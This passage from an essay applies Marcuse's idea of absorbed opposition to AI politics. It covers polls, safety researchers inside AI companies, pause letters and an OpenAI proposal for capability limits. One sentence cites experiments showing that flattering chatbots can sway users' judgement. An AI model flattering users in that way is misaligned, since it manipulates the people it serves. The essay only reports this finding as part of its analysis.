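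If using AI made people stop objecting to it, the heaviest users should be the least worried. Comparing age groups is a rough test of this. AP-NORC has found that young adults lead other age groups in adopting AI, yet Ortutay and Sanders report that people under 30 are more concerned about its development than people over 60. Young people have other reasons to worry, including their first jobs, so this doesn't prove that using AI makes anyone more critical. A better test would be to ask people what limits on AI they want before they have an agent, then ask the same people again two years later. The experiments on flattering chatbots suggest that a product can influence its users' judgement, but they did not test whether it changes what users want from the government.

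Agents may also weaken opposition in a way that has little to do with contentment. Once clinics and shops expect agents to make bookings, a person without one may wait longer for an appointment. That person might still want AI slowed but be unable to refuse it without being put at a disadvantage, and the opposition would then lose its leverage.

Another person Ortutay and Sanders interviewed already sounds like this. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take his job and hasn't come to like them, but he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". If many people feel as he does, the share who think AI is developing too fast could stay at 64 per cent for years without slowing its development.

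### Critics on the payroll

Some of the people who give the gravest warnings about AI work for the companies that build it. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

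Marcuse would suspect that working at an AI company narrows a researcher's objections. A researcher may join believing that nobody should build a certain kind of system, and then spend the year deciding whether one version of it has passed its tests. The tests are useful, just as the clean washrooms were at the Hawthorne Works, but the researcher is now asking whether a version is acceptable instead of whether to build the system at all. Employees also often own shares in the company, so they have a personal interest in its success.

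These researchers may instead stay because they can do more good inside. Outsiders usually can't examine an unfinished model or delay its release, and if all the cautious people left, the company would probably carry on with less cautious ones. Bengio and the researchers who stay could share the same aim and disagree only about where to pursue it, so neither staying nor leaving shows that anyone has been absorbed. Even the workers' delegates at the Caltex refinery, who depended completely on the firm, began to question how it was run.

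Several written demands are better evidence than anyone's choice of employer. In March 2023 Bengio and thousands of others signed a letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months, but the laboratories did not pause. In October 2025 he and others who had signed the letter signed a statement that asked for much more. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The ban has not been adopted so far.

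In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to criticise their employers without retaliation. In 2025 California passed a law that gave them part of what they wanted. It protects employees of the largest AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it does not cover every kind of criticism.

There is little record of what individual researchers wanted before a company hired them. Someone could compare what they had published about pausing AI with what they wrote after five years at the company. If many had moved from asking for a pause to asking for better tests, it would be reasonable to suspect that the company had absorbed their opposition, although some might have changed their minds because the systems turned out safer than they had feared.

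### OpenAI's proposal of limits

On 30 November 2026 Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. This proposal is the newest candidate for absorption, and the best one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) explains that the limits would rise over time, and that a company would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

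Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 per cent support for independent safety standards for AI companies. In asking for independent standards, the public is asking for someone other than the companies to decide. An agreement between companies could substitute a number for that demand, and leave the companies to choose the number and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. The public would then be in the same position as the man with the bad back at the imaginary benefits office, who wanted to dispute the rule but could dispute only his score.

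The proposal also has less suspicious explanations. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and they may mean it. A company that stops alone will lose customers to its rivals, so one that wanted to stop would have to propose something like this. Such a company may also want limits that hold back its competitors more than itself. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that companies could easily game the measure and that it misses much of what makes a model capable. His objections are technical, and a better measure might resolve them, but no measure would settle who should set the limit.

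Nobody has yet given up anything in return for the proposal, which was days old when Kaplan answered it. It could equally become a first step towards independent standards, if governments took over the limits and empowered outside inspectors to enforce them. Whether it absorbs its critics depends on what they still ask for once the companies have agreed on a numerical limit.

### Which claim fares better

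The claim about rivalry holds up better, but only as it applies to rulers. American officials have cited competition with China to resist rules that many Americans want, and the public hesitates when pollsters say that caution would mean falling behind. But rivalry has not united Americans behind the AI race, although Marcuse's account of the Cold War suggests that it would. Even officials' resistance to rules may be due as much to the industry's lobbying and its promise of growth as to fear of China.

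None of these examples is a completed case of absorption. Data centre opponents won, the leading outside critics are asking for more than they did in 2023, and people who use AI still say it is moving too fast. A defender of Marcuse could fairly say that it is still early, since the French and Italian Communist parties took decades to settle into parliament and ChatGPT is four years old.

A sudden Chinese advance in AI would be the best test of the claim about rivalry. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, Congress funded science and student loans within a year. If a similar shock cut the share of Americans who think AI is developing too fast from 64 per cent to 40, and the share stayed there, Marcuse would have been right about the public as well as officials. A proposal for a verifiable agreement to slow AI development in both countries would test whether he was right about their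 rulers. His argument would be stronger if both governments rejected the agreement but could not identify a flaw in the inspections, and weaker if they signed it or if the Congress that takes office in January 2027 passed binding limits after a full debate about China.

The towns that have just voted are the places to watch for absorption. Hinojosa's moratorium would end once Texas had passed its laws, so opponents who stopped campaigning then would not be an example, because they would have got what she promised them. But suppose that in 2029 a company offers Piqua cheap electricity and a new school, and the city repeals its ban. If residents who had wanted a permanent say over such projects no longer saw any need for one, that would be the absorption Marcuse described.
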